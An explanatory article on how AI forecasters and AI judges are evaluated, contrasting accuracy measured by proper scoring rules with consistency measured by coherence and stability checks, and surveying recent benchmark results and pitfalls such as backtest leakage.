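# Rewarding accuracy versus rewarding consistency when evaluating AI forecasting and judgment

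## What is the difference between being accurate and being consistent?

An AI system that forecasts events or grades work is accurate if its answers turn out close to the truth, and consistent if its answers fit together across related questions, repeats of the same question, and time, whether or not they are true.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an AI system that gives each of two election candidates a 60% chance of winning. Exactly one of them will win, so the chances should add up to 100%. Because they add up to 120%, anyone can see months before the vote that the forecasts are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong, or whether both are. If the real chances are 60% and 40%, the first forecast is accurate and the second is 20 points too high. If they are 50% and 50%, both are 10 points too high. Forecasts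 of 90% and 10% would have been consistent, but in an even race each would have been off by 40 points.

An AI forecaster states probabilities for events whose outcomes it does not yet know. Most rely on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, describes one from the company Cassi AI that splits a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, runs several models, and uses another model to produce a final probability from their reasoning. The paper finds that AI models have likely matched superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, but the institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate. In December, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*,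 reported that ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to luck. AI forecasters are therefore now roughly as good as the best people, but they still make basic mistakes. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, lists occasional failures to apply probability correctly among their flaws.

An AI judge grades, ranks or decides between pieces of work or cases. It might mark an essay, pick the better of two chatbot answers, or recommend for or against bail.

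### Accuracy

Accuracy is how close answers are to outcomes or trusted labels, averaged over many questions. Averaging is needed because one forecast is very little evidence of accuracy. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. Evaluators therefore wait until many questions have resolved, meaning their outcomes are known, and then compute a score such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. For an AI judge, trusted labels replace outcomes. A label might record which of two answers to a maths problem is correct, or the mark that experienced examiners gave an essay.

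A forecaster described as "right on average" may have small errors on average, ignoring their direction, or it may have errors that cancel out. Suppose five of ten events will happen, and a forecaster gives 0% to those five and 100% to the other five. Its errors (forecast minus outcome) are −1 for the first five and +1 for the rest, so they average zero, and it correctly predicts that five events will happen in total. But it is completely confident and wrong about every event, so its Brier score is 1, the worst possible.

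### Three kinds of consistency

Consistency is an umbrella term for three properties of one system's answers.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. Giving each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning is incoherent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives an example that doesn't involve a sum: a forecaster that puts a football team's chance of winning the World Cup at 50% must put its chance of surviving the group stage at 50% or more. Real failures are often less obvious. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model, in separate sessions, about a stock's return on the next trading day. It gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a return in either range, which should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two.

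Repeat stability means giving the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a language model produced a forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance in the 18,225 forecasts came from differences between the responses, and very little came from the repetition. Rewording is usually a harder test than repetition. One pair of questions written by Fluri and Paleka's group asks, in two different phrasings, whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will drop below half by 2035, and both versions should get the same probability.

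A system can repeat its answers and still be incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar's main test model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave identical answers across five passes 95% of the time, yet its probabilities were incoherent. A forecaster can also be coherent on each run but unstable between runs, for example by giving two candidates 30% and 70% on one run and 45% and 55% on the next.

The third property is orderly change over time. A good forecast should move when news arrives, but not in a predictable way. The forecaster's expected future probability should equal its present one, which mathematicians call the martingale property. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a bill a 50% chance of becoming law. A committee votes tomorrow, and the forecaster thinks a yes and a no are equally likely. It would say 80% after a yes and 40% after a no. The average of those is 60%, so to be consistent it should say 60% today.

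None of these three properties involves anybody else's answers. In *Introduction to the special issue*, on standards of human judgment, Dunwoody (2009) proposed distinguishing coherence within one person from coherence between people, and the same distinction is useful for machines. A forecaster can disagree with every rival and still be perfectly consistent, or match the consensus on every question while its own answers contradict one another. Agreement also tempts forecasters to herd, shifting their published numbers towards everyone else's. The terms are even more confusing for AI judges because "agreement" often means agreement with human markers, which measures accuracy only if there is good reason to trust the markers.

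### Bias and noise

The connection between repeat stability and accuracy can be made exact. Let a judge mark the same essay many times. Write *e* for the error of one reading (the mark given minus the correct mark) and *b* for the average of *e* over all the readings. That average is the judge's bias on this essay. Each error then splits into a steady part and a leftover:

*e* = *b* + (*e* − *b*)

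Squaring both sides gives

*e*² = *b*² + 2*b*(*e* − *b*) + (*e* − *b*)²

Now average over the readings. The first term stays as it is. The middle term vanishes, because the leftovers average to zero by construction. The last term is the variance of the readings, and its square root, the standard deviation, is the noise. So

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist told Nesterak that this equation is "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it puts noise on an equal footing with bias.

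Suppose two judges mark the same essay. Judge X always marks 4 points too high, so its bias is 4, its noise is zero, and its mean squared error is 16. Judge Y has no bias, but its marks scatter around the right one with a standard deviation of 5, so its mean squared error is 25. On a single reading, X is both more accurate and more consistent. But if Y reads the essay several times independently and reports the mean, its error falls, because averaging *n* independent readings divides the variance by *n*. With two readings Y's error is 12.5, which is already lower than X's, and with four it is 6.25. X's error stays at 16 however many readings are averaged, because every reading has the same bias.

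People usually average forecasts to reduce noise. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues studied probability estimates from geopolitical forecasting tournaments and found that simple averaging works almost entirely in this way.

However, the example relies heavily on the errors in Y's readings being independent. If they have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the mean of four readings has an error of 25 × (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4, or about 15.6, barely better than X. And if a language model returns the same answer almost every time, averaging its answers changes almost nothing. When Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers from their model, its incoherence fell only modestly.

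Some AI judges do behave like X. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve AI judges each mark 977 Brazilian practice essays at least three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human marks were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. Whatever the correct marks were, at least one of those two must have been off by about 110 points on average. One or two readings were enough to give a stable mark, and further readings did not bring the judges up to human accuracy. A steady offset is at least easy to correct, since anyone who knows that X marks 4 points too high can subtract 4. Measuring the offset requires essays with trusted marks, and Sunkavalli found that between 30 and 100 of them were enough to remove most of the error that this kind of correction can remove.

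Noise, by contrast, can be measured without an answer key. Kahneman recommends that organisations run a "noise audit", in which several employees who do the same job judge the same realistic case and their answers are compared. Executives at one insurance company expected underwriters' answers to differ by about 10%, but the actual difference was closer to 55%. This is scatter between people, while Y's is scatter within one judge, but the arithmetic is the same. An evaluator who only asks an AI judge the same question repeatedly can therefore measure noise, the second term of the equation, but learns nothing about the first.

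### The four combinations

A system can be accurate, consistent, both or neither, and there are examples of all four. Several come from *Reliability without Validity*, in which Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges on choosing the better of two answers. One of their test sets, JudgeBench, contains 350 items with objectively correct verdicts, and guessing would get about half of them right. They also measured test-retest reliability, which is how closely a judge agrees with itself when it sees the same items again, where 1 is perfect.

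Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was both accurate and consistent. Its test-retest reliability was about 0.98, and it matched 96% of the JudgeBench labels. Alibaba's small model Qwen 3 8B was even more repeatable, at 0.99 on a second test set called MT-Bench, but it matched only about 65% of the JudgeBench labels. It was repeatable partly because it had the strongest tendency of all 21 judges to favour an answer for its position, first or second, and it was consistent only when the same comparison was repeated unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was neither accurate nor consistent. On JudgeBench, it matched about 68% of the labels and reversed 38% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

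Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, is a good example of a system that is accurate but inconsistent. Fluri and colleagues gave it 200,000 positions without pawns, where even a novice could see that rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, and compared its evaluations of the equivalent boards. The evaluations were usually close, but in 0.6% of positions they differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In one case, rotating the board changed the player's estimated winning chances by 69%.

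A perfectly accurate forecaster must also be coherent, because actual outcomes are always consistent with one another. Exactly one candidate wins an election, for example, and no team wins the World Cup after going out in the group stage. Any incoherence therefore means at least some error. But a coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its forecasts are useless, even though they are perfectly coherent on any set of questions about those stocks.

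### Correspondence and coherence in human judgment

Psychologists distinguished between accuracy and consistency well before anyone applied the distinction to AI. In a 1996 book that Dunwoody quotes at length, Kenneth Hammond divided research on human judgment into two camps. One evaluates judgments by correspondence, meaning their empirical accuracy, regardless of how the person reached them. The other evaluates them by coherence, meaning whether they satisfy logic or some other formal model, regardless of their accuracy. Hammond's "coherence" is broader than agreement with the laws of probability. He argued that the choice of standard largely determines the conclusion. Two researchers could therefore disagree about the competence of the same people and both be right by their own standard, because people often look irrational when judged by coherence but well adapted to their world when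 judged by correspondence.

### Why the choice matters for AI

Many forecasts that matter for decisions are about events years or decades away, which weakens the case for scoring accuracy alone. One alternative is to backtest the system on past questions whose answers it is supposed not to know, but Paleka and colleagues point out that this is hard to do properly without clear information about a model's training data. Consistency can be measured the day the forecasts are made. Andrews and Sarkar asked for forecasts of a stock's one-day return two, five and ten years ahead, and immediately found that a bettor could exploit the incoherence in them for a guaranteed gain of 0.7% to 0.8% of the money staked. The accuracy of those forecasts won't be known until the dates arrive.

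Some outcomes are never known. A court that jails a suspect will not find out whether that person would have offended on bail. As AI systems improve, people may be unable to check some of their judgments, just as they already can't check an AI's evaluation of a single chess position.

AI work on consistency began with that last problem. Researchers had long tested whether models give stable outputs when the input changes in harmless ways, but mostly on tasks with known answers. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues proposed using such tests where no answer is available. Their premise is that people who cannot tell whether a decision is correct can often still state a rule that correct decisions must follow, based on how the true answers to related questions must fit together. If a system's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the evaluator may not know which.

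Researchers tested the consistency of bail decisions by GPT-3.5-turbo, a current model at the time. They made the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects clearly better or worse and changed nothing else. In 78 cases the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Almost no one would argue that an extra crime should help a suspect get bail, so these decisions are inconsistent even where reasonable people disagree about whether the suspect should get it.

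Inconsistent judgments show that a model has made a mistake, but consistent ones don't show that it is accurate, as the three researchers noted. For example, a judge that refused bail to everyone would pass the consistency test on all 1,560 suspects. The researchers suspected that the failure rate was as low as 5% because the cases had so few features that the model could apply simple rules, which tend to be consistent but aren't necessarily legally correct.

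## How do proper scoring rules reward accuracy?

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. The two most common scores for AI forecasters, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, are strictly proper.

Let *p* be the stated probability of an event, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a single question,

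Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

logarithmic score = *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all its questions. One of the two terms in the logarithmic score is always zero, so the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. People often flip its sign and call it log loss, so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. If a forecaster says 70% and the event happens, its Brier score is 0.09 and its log loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.36. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.49 and 1.20.

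### Why honest reports score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but is free to report any *p*. By its own lights, it will score (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q* − 2*qp* + *p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The report *p* affects the expected score only through (*p* − *q*)², which is zero if the forecaster reports its belief *q* and positive otherwise. If the belief is 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 80% raises it to 0.22, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30.

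The logarithmic score has the same property. Its expected value is *q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), whose slope with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). The slope is positive when *p* is below *q*, zero when they are equal, and negative when *p* is above *q*, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster honestly reports *q*.

The algebra also works if *q* is how often events of a given kind really happen. Developers who tune an AI forecaster to lower its Brier score therefore push its stated probabilities towards the true frequencies.

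The leftover term, *q*(1 − *q*), rewards knowledge because it is largest at 50% and shrinks to zero as the forecaster becomes certain. Suppose a forecaster at 70% could do research that would move it to either 95% or 45%, with equal chances. Its expected score would improve from 0.21 to about 0.15, the average of 0.0475 and 0.2475. Honest reporting gives a forecaster the best expected score for what it currently knows, so it has to learn more to do better.

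Absolute error, the plain distance between *p* and *y*, might seem a more natural choice than squared error, but it is improper. The expected absolute error is

*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − (2*q* − 1)*p*

If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability of *p*, the expected absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which falls as *p* rises. Dishonestly reporting 100% therefore lowers the expected error to 0.30, from 0.42 for an honest report of 70%. A forecaster scored this way should report 100% for any belief above 50% and 0% for any belief below it.

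Many papers on AI forecasting also report the percentage of questions on which the forecaster gave the correct answer a probability above 50%, and call it "accuracy". This measure doesn't push forecasters to extremes, but it doesn't reward honesty either, because a forecaster that is 95% sure can say 51% and get the same score. It also hides skill on rare events, since a forecaster can nearly always be right by favoring "no". Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept it as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes–no questions.

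### Confident misses

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a forecaster is very confident and wrong. The table gives the penalty for one forecast of an event that does not happen.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a miss at 99% confidence about four times as much as a miss at 50%, and a miss at 99.9% only slightly more than one at 99%. Under log loss, the penalty keeps growing as confidence rises, and a single miss at 100% makes a forecaster's average loss permanently infinite. Which score is better depends on what the forecasts are for. If someone will act on the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% risk of disaster, the Brier score's penalty for overconfidence is too small. But under log loss, one mistake, which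 might not be the forecaster's, can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts.

Questions sometimes resolve wrongly. Paleka and Goel's group notes that the prediction market Polymarket has repeatedly had mistaken or disputed resolutions, and that one automatically generated dataset had an error rate between 1% and 5%. Suppose 2% of resolutions are wrong and a forecaster is justifiably 99.9% sure that the answer is "yes". The recorded answer will be "yes" only about 97.9% of the time, so the forecaster gets a better expected score by reporting 97.9% than its honest 99.9%. The gain is only 0.0004 under the Brier score but 0.044 under log loss, so under log loss wrong resolutions give forecasters a real reason to avoid extreme probabilities.

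### Calibration and discrimination

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. Sort the questions into groups by stated probability, so that all the 10% forecasts are together, all the 20% forecasts are together, and so on. Let *f* be the stated probability in a group, *o* the fraction of its events that happened, and *m* the fraction of all the events that happened. Then

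Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)² − average of (*o* − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*)

where each group counts in proportion to its number of questions. Murphy called the three parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better. Murphy's "resolution" has nothing to do with the settling of a question. It measures how well the forecaster separates events that are likely to happen from events that aren't, and the clearer name for it is discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

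Suppose four forecasters each answer the same 100 questions, half of which turn out "yes". Ann says 50% every time. The others each sort the questions into 50 unlikely events and 50 likely ones. Bob says 30% for the unlikely events and 70% for the likely ones, and these match the actual frequencies, since 15 of his unlikely events and 35 of his likely ones happen. Cat sorts the questions exactly as Bob does but says 10% and 90%. Dan also says 10% and 90%, but he sorts better, and 5 of his unlikely events and 45 of his likely ones happen.

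| Forecaster | Reliability | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Cat | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Dan | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless because they don't distinguish one question from another. Cat knows as much as Bob, but her overconfidence cancels out the benefit of that knowledge, so she scores no better than Ann. Anyone who sees Cat's record can easily correct her forecasts by replacing her 10% with 30% and her 90% with 70%. Ann's forecasts can't be improved this way because she gives the same answer to every question.

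Rewarding calibration alone would therefore be a mistake. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals, where forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster that gives everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. It is worse calibrated, because one in five of its 10% forecasts came true. But the Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks it ahead, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

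### Contradictory answers

The informed forecaster's probabilities add up to only 97.5%, although exactly one cardinal will become pope. The Brier score doesn't measure this inconsistency, because an evaluator scores each question separately and then averages the scores. The logarithmic score doesn't measure it either when applied to a set of yes–no questions.

Scoring rules can still penalize incoherent answers, because such answers must contain errors. The forecaster that gives each of two candidates a 60% chance receives a penalty of 0.16 on the winner and 0.36 on the loser, whoever wins, for an average of 0.26. Saying 50% for each would have guaranteed 0.25, so the contradiction adds 0.01 to its penalty. A coherent forecaster that says 90% and 10% receives 0.01 if its favourite wins and 0.81 otherwise. If the race is really even, its expected penalty is 0.41, much worse than the incoherent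 forecaster's. This ranking is correct as a measure of accuracy. But if a benchmark asks about only one of the two candidates, nobody will notice the contradiction.

### How many questions does it take?

Proper scores give forecasters the right incentive on average, but luck has a large effect on the score for any one question. To compare two AI forecasters, an evaluator can give both the same questions, subtract one Brier score from the other on each question, and average the differences. If the questions are independent, the standard error of this average is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences across questions and *n* is the number of questions.

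For a result to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, the average has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting that far, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. So *d* must be 2.80 times *s*/√*n*, which gives

*n* = (2.80 × *s* / *d*)²

A realistic value for *d* is 0.003. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, reports a gap of roughly this size between second and fourth place on the company's own leaderboard. If we assume *s* is 0.08, then *n* = (2.80 × 0.08 / 0.003)², or about 5,600 questions.

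Halving the difference quadruples the number of questions needed, so improvements become harder to detect as the leading systems get closer together. Raising *s* to 0.12 increases the number to more than 12,500. Questions are also rarely independent. A single presidential election can affect the answers to dozens of questions about the following year's policies, which then provide much less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

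With 1,430 questions and the same assumed spread, the smallest difference that an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting is about 0.006. Consistent with this, FutureSearch ran nine AI agents on 1,430 questions and couldn't separate four whose Brier scores were within 0.004 of one another.

Running the agents is fairly cheap. At FutureSearch's price of about a dollar per forecast, running two agents on 5,600 questions would cost around $11,000. Finding 5,600 questions with known answers is much harder. The Good Judgment Project, the best-known human forecasting tournament, resolved about 500 questions in four years, and at that rate 5,600 would take about 45 years. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has scored about 12,000 in a decade, many of them recently and through an automated pipeline. Developers also replace the models being tested while evaluators wait for questions to resolve.

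### Leaks in backtests

A backtest gives scores within hours, but the outcomes can leak to the forecaster. Paleka and colleagues found several ways this happens.

A forecaster can sometimes infer the answer to a question from its inclusion in a backtest. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster given the question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is "no", because "yes" could not have been confirmed yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way and required no forecasting. Questions written afterwards from news reports can also reveal their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street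 in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes–no questions from that dataset.

Search engines can also leak information from after the forecast date into a backtest. Many AI forecasters search for news before they answer, so developers restrict the backtest's searches to pages from before that date. But websites update old pages without changing the date, and today's search engines rank old pages using what people have learned since. When Paleka and Goel's group searched for "jan 6" and allowed only results from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

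The model's training data may also include information from after its official cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 could not identify any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to November 15. This isn't conclusive, because newspapers were already discussing a possible meeting in October and the answer could have been a guess.

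Evaluators can reduce these problems by keeping only questions whose answer, whatever it was, could have been confirmed by the time of the test, and by using only events from at least a few months after the model's stated cutoff, or after its release. The researchers don't show that leaks inflated any particular published result, only that they could have. That possibility still makes small differences in backtests hard to trust, because a leak that affects a few percent of questions can easily change a score by more than 0.003.

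A backtest can favour one model over another even if no answers leak. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first among FutureSearch's nine agents, but its training data also ran closest to the dates of the questions. FutureSearch tested it for leaks and found none. Its leaderboard notes say it can't rule out a subtler advantage, because a model trained on more recent news can search more effectively even without information about the outcomes.

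Backtests also don't help with long-range forecasts. Testing a ten-year forecast today requires a question from ten years ago, and every current model has learned about those ten years in training.

### Uneven difficulty

A forecaster that always states the correct base rate *b* has an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Average scores are therefore a poor way to compare forecasters unless they answered the same questions, and even then the uncertain questions affect the averages most.

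Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores about 0.125. Another that knows nothing about the rare events but improves its score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.1. The second forecaster has the better (lower) score, although the first would be far more valuable to someone worried about wars or pandemics.

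This problem is extreme in ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and they and the newest models have no questions in common, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. For questions taken from prediction markets, the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data. On 57 such questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173, which means they did slightly better than the market.

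The institute then converts the adjusted scores to an index on which higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores about 50. The conversion depends on the average difficulty of all the market questions resolved so far, an average that keeps changing. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old and their adjusted score stayed the same. Comparing index values from different dates is therefore misleading.

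### How good are AI forecasters now?

AI forecasters have overtaken the general public on ForecastBench. The public's median forecast once ranked second, behind the superforecasters, but by October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd.

The comparison with superforecasters is closer. In July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had likely reached parity, Cassi AI's system became one of the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. By August 11, its index on those questions was 76.6 and theirs was 75.6. For ForecastBench's two kinds of question combined, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.41). AI seems to be further ahead on the other kind, which ForecastBench generates automatically from data such as share prices and conflict statistics. On a preliminary leaderboard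 for those questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares steadily improving machines with a single old measurement of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But the institute accepts that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it has announced a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

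A second reason for caution is that entrants on market questions can see a recent market price. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who copied that price would get an index of about 70.9. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it. Of 527 sets of forecasts, including the superforecasters', 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters also had the price, so the comparison with them is still fair in that respect, but a good score on these questions is mostly evidence that a system can use a market price.

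In its contests between ten professionals and the ten best bots, Metaculus avoids this problem by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and both sides answer the same new questions during the same season. The score is based on the logarithmic rule, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. On a yes–no question, −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. Wilson lists the results so far:

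| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals win by a significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but it is much less clear whether they or the professionals are ahead now. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That range includes zero, so either group could be better. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

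The best individual people still have an edge over the best individual bots. When forecasters were ranked individually, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament where bots compete with anyone who enters, de Neufville found AI agents in five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first, while the contest was still under way. He considers such tournaments closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The results from both platforms are consistent with AI equaling the best human forecasters, but showing that it beats them would take many more questions than either platform has used for that comparison.

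## How can consistency be measured before any outcome is known?

An evaluator can measure consistency before any outcome is known by asking a forecaster several logically connected questions and checking whether the stated probabilities are consistent with those connections. Psychologists had tested people this way before Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the method to AI in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked for the probabilities of related events separately, then combined the answers into expressions that equal zero if the answers follow the laws of probability.

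### Building the questions

Paleka and colleagues automated the procedure for forecasting. They start with ordinary forecasting questions, some from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold and others written by a language model. Two examples are whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and whether Canada will implement a nationwide AI policy by then.

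GPT-4o then writes questions that are logically related to these, such as whether both events will happen. Some combinations are too strange to be a fair test, such as a question about SpaceX's value if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows by 40%. A language model therefore rates how relevant the questions in each pair are to each other, and the researchers keep only the highest-rated pairs.

Another language model then checks that the logical relation holds. If a question and its supposed negation have slightly different deadlines, for example, both could turn out true, and a forecaster could sensibly give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Without this check, some violations would be the question writer's mistakes rather than the forecaster's. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand and still warned that a reader might take some pairs to describe different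 events.

The forecaster answers each question in a separate session, without seeing the others. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) explain in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that a model that sees all the options together can make its numbers add up, which hides any incoherence. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, about ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, one candidate at a time. Its total confidence for a question, adjusted for overlapping answers, often exceeded 100% and tended to be higher on questions it had answered wrongly.

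Separate sessions also have a drawback, because naming a possible answer can raise a model's confidence in it. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's example, a model with no information about a person called Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to a birth year of 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. They note that this may not be strictly irrational, since each prompt contains different information. But the two probabilities add up to 120%, so anyone who relies on both answers is relying on at least one that is wrong.

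### The rules

Paleka and colleagues test ten rules. The table gives the main six, with example forecasts that satisfy all of them. P(A) is the forecaster's stated probability of A. Here, A is the American law and B is the Canadian policy.

| Rule | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 50% + 50% = 100% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 50% = 50% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(C) if A implies C | 50% for the law by 2028 ≤ 55% for the law by 2029 |
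| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 50% + 40% = 30% + 60% |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 50% × 60% = 30% |
| Expected evidence | P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A) + P(B if not A) × P(not A) | 40% = 60% × 50% + 20% × 50% |

The and/or rule works because adding P(A) to P(B) counts twice the cases where both events happen. P(A or B) counts them only once, so the right-hand side also includes P(A and B). The conditional rule breaks a joint event into two steps, the American law passing and then Canada acting given that it has passed.

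Under the expected-evidence rule, the forecast for Canada must equal the average of the forecasts with and without the American law, weighted by the probability of each case. This is close to the martingale property, but the forecaster states all the probabilities today, so an evaluator can check them without waiting for news.

Some consistency rules are much easier to satisfy than others. If a forecaster gives a law a 50% chance of passing by one deadline, the consequence rule allows any probability from 50% to 100% that it passes by a later deadline. The negation rule allows only one probability for "not A" once P(A) is fixed.

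### Profit against a market maker

A forecaster almost never satisfies the equations exactly, so evaluators need to measure how badly it breaks them. Suppose it gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation. Paleka and colleagues treat such probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning.

If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat a winning set of bets forever and make an unlimited profit. The researchers therefore imagine a logarithmic market maker, an automated bookmaker whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from *p* to *r* receives log *r* − log *p* if the event happens and log(1 − *r*) − log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Each payment is the logarithmic score of the new price minus that of the old one, and a negative payment is a loss.

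In the example, the trader's best choice is to move the prices of both the event and its negation from 60% to 50%. The trader loses about 0.182 on the one that happens (log 0.5 − log 0.6) and gains about 0.223 on the one that doesn't (log 0.5 − log 0.4), for a total profit of about 0.04 whatever the outcome. The forecaster's total logarithmic score would therefore have been about 0.04 better if it had said 50% both times.

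For a stated probability *a* for an event and *b* for its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is

profit = −2 log(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

The profit is zero when *a* + *b* = 1. For most of the other rules, the formulas are too complicated to be useful, so the researchers compute the profit numerically. They count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation, which is the profit when *a* is 50% and *b* is 60%. Forecasts of 50% and 51% produce a profit of only about 0.0001, so small inconsistencies don't count.

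They also use a frequentist measure, which compares the size of a violation with the noise that a good forecaster might have. Imagine a forecaster that simulates the future 400 times and reports how often an event happens. Its answers would miss the rules slightly by chance. For negation, the measure is

|*a* + *b* − 1| / √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))
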